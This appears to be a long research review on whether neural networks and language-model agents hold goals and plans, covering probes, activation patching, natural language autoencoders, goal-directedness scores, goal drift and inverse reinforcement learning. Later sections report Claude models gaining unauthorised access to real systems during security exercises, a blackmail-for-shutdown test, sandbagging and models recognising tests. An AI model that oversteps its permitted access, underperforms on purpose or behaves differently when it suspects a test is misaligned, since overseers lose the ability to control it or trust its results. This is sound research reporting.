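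In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese branched off from the path to the corner, three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71% accurate. The straight-line distance from the branching point to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for walking distance.

About halfway through the 3.5-million-parameter network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the preferred move at the branching point in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11%.

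Changing one of the 32,768 activations at this stage could send the agent towards a different part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well the further the chosen place was from the route to the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues describe these results as evidence of several goals that depend on context. The cheese channels represent a goal in a modest sense, like the number 65 in the cruise control, because changing what they register changes where the agent heads. But if the agent weighed cheese against the corner and planned its route, the walking distance should affect its choice. The separate effect of straight-line distance looks more like an attraction that gets stronger when the cheese is nearby. "Drawn to nearby cheese and to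 the top right corner" therefore describes the network better than "wants cheese".

### Could the search serve another goal?

The Sokoban network is the clearest case of learnt planning, since it meets all three tests and researchers can explain much of how it builds its plans. But it may not have a general search procedure that could be redirected to another goal. An engineer can make a conventional chess program search for losing moves by swapping its scores for winning and losing, without changing the search procedure. None of these studies found a comparable setting inside a trained network.

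In the Sokoban network, the objective is built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. The experiments changed the direction a box moved, but not what counted as solving the level. In the maze network, researchers could partly change the destination, but they decoded the position of the cheese, not a route to it. Leela's network looks ahead, but the chess studies did not try to make it look ahead for a different purpose.

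A stronger test would be to give the Sokoban network a new objective, such as lining the boxes up against a wall, while leaving the weights that extend and prune routes unchanged. If it then planned well for the new objective, its search would be separate from its original goal.

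## Can goals and plans be read from inside a language model?

A language model writes one token at a time and is trained on text to predict the next one. In principle, it could write a whole essay without planning ahead. Yet a probe can often use the model's current activations to predict words it will write several tokens later. As with the game-playing networks, this alone is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

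### Preparing for later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information about later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful for later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, a model partway through a story about a trial may represent the topic "law" because that helps it choose the next word. A probe could then guess that "judge" will soon appear, though the model has done nothing to prepare for it.

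Training can produce pre-caching because language models use the activations they computed for earlier tokens. Gradient descent therefore adjusts those earlier computations to reduce later errors as well. Wu and colleagues blocked later errors from influencing earlier computations, so training improved each computation only for predicting its own next token. If such a *myopic* model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't matter much.

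The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. A small model receives a stream of random numbers and occasionally has to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten and add up the results. This is much easier if the model computes the function for each number as it arrives. When 30% of the steps asked for the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

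The result was very different on ordinary text, which Wu and colleagues tested using models with the design of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The standard version had a loss of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a version that couldn't look back at earlier tokens 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of looking back without preparing anything for later. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

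Even if a model does some pre-caching, probes may be detecting something else. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached information contributed less to predictions of later tokens than information the model was using to predict the next token.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Better evidence of planning comes from changing the supposed plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million *features*. Each feature ideally becomes active for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". They could then trace which features contributed to a particular word.

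Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

Several interventions showed that these features affected what it wrote:

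- Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, so that it led up to "habit".
- Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. It had no effect at other tokens.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the planned word 70% of the time.

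In one of these poems, the first line ended in "light" and the model originally continued with a line about a peaceful night. After the researchers added "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line doesn't rhyme with the first, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its last word. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

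This is both a readable plan and a causal effect, two of the kinds of evidence researchers looked for in game-playing networks. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their readable network had no features for some of the words. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to report.

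### How common is this kind of planning?

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it has two parts. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write something earlier that prepares for the word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

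One study tested five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when it should, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features representing the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong.

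Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. However, the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. These models seem to represent little about how the second line will end when they start it, then retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line as the end approaches.

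Other open models also differ from Claude. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same kind of poem but switched between planning and improvising on programming tasks, sometimes from one token to the next. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only Gemma-3-27B used information at the line break to choose its rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) analysed 8,640 lines by smaller open models and found no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break. The results don't show whether these models improvise or the study's tools missed the plan.

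The results are consistent with planning increasing with model size, but comparing model families is still difficult because the method needs a readable network trained to imitate each model. Hanna and Ameisen note a lack of such networks for similarly capable models outside the Qwen3 family. They suggest that the training method also affects planning. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own output, which should encourage more planning.

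How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small models trained on artificial grammars with others trained to find paths. Before producing any output, the grammar models had computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding models had also computed a good deal about later steps.

### An agent that reads a map

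Arghal and colleagues also used a path-finding task, in which GPT-OSS-20B moves through a grid towards a goal square. The model receives the grid as text, with one token for each square, and reasons briefly before choosing each move. They varied the grid's size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and its walls from none to a full maze.

Arghal and colleagues let the agent see the whole grid, partly because it had struggled in trials where fog hid some squares. In those trials, it retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, did the same.

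When the agent could see the whole grid, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues also reflected or rotated grids, swapped rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner, as the maze-solving network sometimes did.

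The agent was worse at ignoring keys. In the grids where it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers also built a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. They suspect that the model learnt during training to associate keys with progress in games.

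To find out what the model represented about the grid, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe classified the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was nearly 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe.

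The resulting map is blurred. The probe usually found the goal and the agent but also marked neighbouring squares, and it often missed walls. Its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were still less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

### Judging moves by the agent's own map

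An agent that steps away from its goal may not be pursuing that goal, or may be mistaken about where it is. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by working out the best moves on the decoded map and comparing them with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Errors on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
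|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's errors would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. This partly answers the problem of the novice chess player, where an observer can excuse any blunder by inventing a suitable false belief. Here the observer can't fit the beliefs to the moves, because the probe was trained only on the contents of the grids, not on the agent's moves.

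Some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. A more serious problem is that, at every size, the decoded map predicts the agent's moves slightly or considerably worse than the true grid does. It should predict them better if it were what the agent believed.

Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse case, moves that were optimal on the true grid but not on the decoded map. Comparing the two cases lets us estimate how often each map was right when they disagreed. On 7 × 7 grids, about 8.6% of all moves were optimal only on the true grid and about 1.3% only on the decoded map, so the decoded map's mistakes came mostly from the probe rather than the agent. On 15 × 15 grids, the figures were about 13.1% and 12.8%, so the decoded map was nearly as good a guide to the agent's moves as the true grid.

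Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to blur in the decoded maps, because their method kept only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed for several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. Part of this increase was inevitable, because a move then had more ways to count as optimal.

### Does the agent use what the probes read?

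The researchers also trained a small decoder network to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't use its earlier guesses to continue a pattern. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the reasoning, it was right 66.5% of the time. The model's next move is practically fixed by then, so many of the remaining errors are probably failures of the decoder.

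Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it. The decoder predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often continue in a straight line. A larger decoder did no better overall, which is some evidence that the decoder was reading information about the route rather than solving the grid itself.

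To test whether the model used any of this information, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal so that different moves became optimal, then copied activations from a run on one version of the grid into a run on the other. This method is called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer at once did.

The success of replacing activations at every layer does not show that the model uses the map that the probe decoded. Replacing all the activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing all those just before the answer can insert a decision that the model has already made.

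The failures don't show that the model ignores the map either. The same information may be present in several layers, so that changing one leaves enough in the others to produce the original move. Arghal and colleagues interpret the result this way. But they lack the kind of evidence that Bush and colleagues obtained from the Sokoban network, where editing a decoded route made the agent follow a different one.

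Even a successful edit to the map would be evidence about what the agent believes, not what it wants. The probe finds the goal square because the prompt marks it, and an agent told to avoid that square would need to know its position just as well.

### A log of beliefs and desires

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme that would cover both. It would explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting a test to pass. He challenges researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would use facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, to list as many of its attitudes as possible over time. Ideally, the log would also include the AI's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

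A log for the agent in the grid might list a belief that the goal is two squares to the right, a desire to reach it, and an intention to move right. Arghal and colleagues, who cite Chalmers, can supply a rough version of the belief and part of the intention. They take the desire from the prompt and check it against the agent's behaviour.

Researchers can sometimes support an entry in such a log by intervening on the model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out which state the question was about, but obtaining it required a separate investigation of one short prompt. Chalmers acknowledges that thought logging is far from trivial and that we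 can do it for people only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour.

### Translating activations into text

The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), is the closest thing to a thought log as of late 2026. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original.

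Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA, which describes a model's activations in words, detected Claude Opus 4.6's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit", without anyone tracing features by hand. NLAs can also suggest how a model interprets its situation. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". NLAs found signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, but in under 1% of the ordinary conversations that Anthropic examined.

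That difference suggests that the descriptions reflect something in the activations. It is harder to know whether they describe what Claude was thinking or what the NLA itself inferred, since the part that writes them is also a copy of Claude. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both parts first train on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. An NLA therefore starts out describing what the model has read rather than what it is computing.

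A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studied an artificial setting where researchers knew the right answers, and found that the two halves of an NLA developed a private code in which false statements helped the second half reconstruct the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the improvement and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

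Anthropic acknowledges that NLA descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text. Its researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. They therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

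Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It uses measurements of how small changes in activations affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that discarding the noisiest measurements makes the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

These tools are part of a change of direction at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*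 (2025).

Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly, partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what led to an action.

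## How strongly do language-model agents pursue the goals they are given?

A language-model agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using all the ability it has. Its success rate and MEG score don't show which, since both depend only on what the agent achieves. For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an interim report on an early set of tests, counted competence as part of goal-directedness because an incompetent agent with a bad goal does little harm. But predicting how an agent will behave once it becomes more capable requires separating effort from ability.

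Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure is *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

An agent that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the agent can do.

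Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. These heights are invented.

| Agent | Achievable with its abilities | Actual | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures well but rushes | 17.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5 |
| Measures badly but takes care | 16.0 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9 |

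The first agent builds the taller tower, but the second is more goal-directed.

### Towers built from unreliable measurements

Everitt and colleagues gave this task to eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task used three, four or five blocks, and each model had 30 runs per setting. An agent could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

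To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to report the height of one block, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that measured this well and made full use of the results:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's own record.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note how tall they really are together.

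The average over 10,000 such simulations is the achievable performance.

There were three other tasks. In the first, the agent knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. Separate tests measured how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it evaluated them and how well it picked the best. In the second, the agent also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The third added the unreliable measurements to the second.

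Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The researchers found that the greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the decline.

The score compared a model's performance with what its separate abilities allowed, so a model could fail at a task and still score highly. No model built the two equal towers perfectly when its actions sometimes went wrong, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its score was lower.

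The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Encouragement made a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of what it could have achieved.

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by asking each agent to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a preset height, and the agent could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to build higher towers. Taking more measurements when measuring is the only task is another sign of persistence, because each additional measurement helps less than the last. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command,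 so a high number of measurements could reflect repetition instead.

### Why a low score means more than a high one

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short, separate task than on a long one. If a model measures carelessly in both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it a score near 1 despite its weak effort. A low score is therefore better evidence of weak effort than a high score is of strong effort.

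A low score can have other causes too. The model may not work out how the parts of the task fit together, though the logs showed that the models nearly always did, some only after a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best. The model may also be pursuing a second goal. Developers often train models to keep their output short and finish promptly, and both conflict with measuring a block 16 times.

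The researchers also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This mostly affected the smaller models and may have removed some of the most aimless behaviour.

In a forum post titled *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa objects that the test is nearly saturated. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa also points out that the test works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, such as stacking blocks, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. Writing a research paper hardly fits this description.

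Kwa thinks the measure could still help detect *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. An unexpectedly low score from a model that normally uses its abilities would be a warning sign. However, a model that also held back on the separate tasks would go undetected.

Newer models have replaced all eight, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Arghal and colleagues extended the idea in their grid experiments by comparing the agent's moves with both the true map and the agent's own decoded map.

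### Staying on course

An agent may also start out pursuing its goal and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this *goal drift*. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every stock was good for one goal and bad for the other. Each quarter, the agent received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain to an agent with the emissions goal that its returns were too low. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

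The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in stocks that serve its goal without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents whose goal was to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, and those whose goal was to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

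Drift almost disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions. A fund manager whose investors keep writing about emissions might conclude that they want him to consider emissions. The messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm. Developers train models to value all three, so an agent that gave in may have been pursuing a different goal rather than weakly pursuing the one it was given.

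In a harder version, the agent first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to minimising emissions and sell the polluting stocks it had bought. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, and the emails increased the drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, never drifting in what it bought in 240 runs, some with a first phase of about 90,000 tokens. But after the longest phase, and under pressure from emails, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell the old stocks. The other models also tended to fail more by not selling than by buying the wrong stocks.

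Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- *Distance from the instructions.* They replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.
- *A complicated portfolio.* They kept the portfolio but deleted the record of how the agent had built it up. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase.
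- *Copying earlier behaviour.* They replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these there were, the worse the agents did afterwards, as if they were continuing the pattern.

The last result is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. Still, the agent's behavior resembles that of the overtrained mice, which kept pressing a lever even when pressing lost them drinks. But the mice formed their habit through training, whereas the agent's habit came from the text in its context, with no change to its weights.

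*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Under pressure from emails and news alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But several began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted.

After 32 quarters under a temporary goal, followed by a takeover, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old stocks, so only asking them what their goal was would not have revealed the problem.

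A second simulation shows why low drift isn't always desirable. The agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, so moving a dying uninsured patient to the front would have counted as drift. Messages urged it to treat the sickest first, and critical patients sometimes died in the queue. Most of the newer models still followed their instructions.

### Consistent and random errors

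An agent might also fail in a different way each time it attempts a task. Hägele and colleagues count such random errors as variance and consistent ones as bias:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure, *error incoherence*, is variance divided by error. In software repair, a program passes or fails each test. If an agent passes a single test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error incoherence is *p*, the success rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, although both have a variance of 0.09. Over many tests, error incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread among them.

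The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The first model's score shouldn't reassure anyone, because it doesn't measure how capable the model is or how often it fails.

The post also objects that a consistent error may come from inability rather than a wrong goal. In one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments, small networks learnt to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and more of their remaining error was random. Hägele and colleagues concluded that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. But the smaller networks fell short because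 they couldn't follow the procedure far enough, not because they were aiming at some other point.

One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for the consistency of errors between attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence as inconsistent. They say their most robust finding is that incoherence increases with longer reasoning and more actions. Differences in success rate don't easily explain that increase, since longer and shorter attempts at the same task were about equally successful.

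*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' own data. It also argues that a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent is indifferent between the answers. For example, someone who likes tea and coffee equally may order tea one day and coffee the next without contradicting themselves.

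To exclude these causes, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to each model 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. They calculated the entropy of the split and converted it into an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions.

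Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some from 2026, averaged about 1.06. Versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow, often harmful material did worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Researchers often use such models to study misaligned goals, but it is hard to say what goal a model has if its identity changes from one answer to the next.

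Because Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, they don't claim that the leading models are coherent. The models also answered single questions rather than carrying out long tasks, so the results are compatible with errors becoming more random as a task goes on.

### Pursuing a task too far

Agents can also pursue a goal too strongly on long tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

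Anthropic identified two recurring problems. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The models pursued the goal they had been given with too little regard for anything else. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that many ethical principles depend on not pursuing a goal by every available means. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

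A mistaken belief that the systems were simulated could have excused the models. Anthropic tested this in the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, by restarting the run from various points and changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

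Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic also simulated the kind of exercise that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If we treat each run as a test that a model passes by avoiding harm, error incoherence is about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. By this measure, the newer models' failures would look more like random accidents, but only because they fail less often.

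Anthropic is cautious about the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

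## Can we tell which goal a system is pursuing?

In the tests of effort and drift, researchers assigned the language-model agents' goals themselves. Someone who inspects a finished system may have to infer its goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding the reward function behind a given policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem in 2000 and pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may explain the same optimal behaviour.

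Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for this:

- *Indifference.* If every state earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the system did.
- *Units.* Rewards, like utilities, can be rescaled without changing which policy is best.
- *Too few situations.* If the shortest path to some cheese passes a piece of bread, a mouse that wants only the cheese and a mouse that likes both may take the same path.

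No experiment can rule out that the system is indifferent between all outcomes, or determine the units in which its preferences should be measured, but neither matters much for prediction. Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity that comes from observing too few situations by watching the system in more environments.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can connect the states of an environment in any way. Suppose a mouse lives on 16 squares, and the experimenter wants to know how much it values each one:

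1. Put the squares in pairs, and let the mouse either stay where it is or move to the other square in the pair. Repeat this with the preferred squares until only one is left. This takes four environments and finds the best square.
2. Find the worst square in the same way, using four more environments.
3. Give the worst square a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. On every other square, let the mouse choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. If it would rather stay than take a 50% chance of the best square, its own square is worth more than 0.5, so the next gamble should offer 75%.

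Each new gamble halves the uncertainty about all the remaining squares at once, so seven more environments are enough to find every value to within 0.01, for a total of 15.

An experimenter with only one environment learns much less. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

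The method assumes that the system behaves optimally in every environment and that the experimenter can build the environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

### Goals and mistakes

If a system makes mistakes, observing it in more environments may not reveal its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who already knows what a system would do in every situation. The observer still has to divide this policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the system's biases and mistakes.

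Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in every maze unless it would have to cross a blue square. It may want cheese and dislike blue, or it may want only cheese and have an irrational fear that keeps it from getting some. But its behaviour also fits three absurd explanations:

- The mouse has no goal, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward function is.
- The mouse gets a reward of 1 for making exactly these moves, and its planner always picks the move with the highest immediate reward.
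- The mouse gets a reward of −1 for making exactly these moves, and its planner always picks the move with the lowest immediate reward.

The second explanation is the twitching robot's utility function again. Penalising complicated goals seemed to deal with the robot, but here the penalty has to cover the planner as well as the goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't exclude the absurd explanations. Their argument is short:

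1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by applying one to the other. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each absurd pair by adding a brief instruction, such as "reward these moves".
3. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair could be.

A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it also has to include which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from experiments in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of what people really want would have to include the size of the bias in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible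 explanation has to be longer, but they don't prove it.

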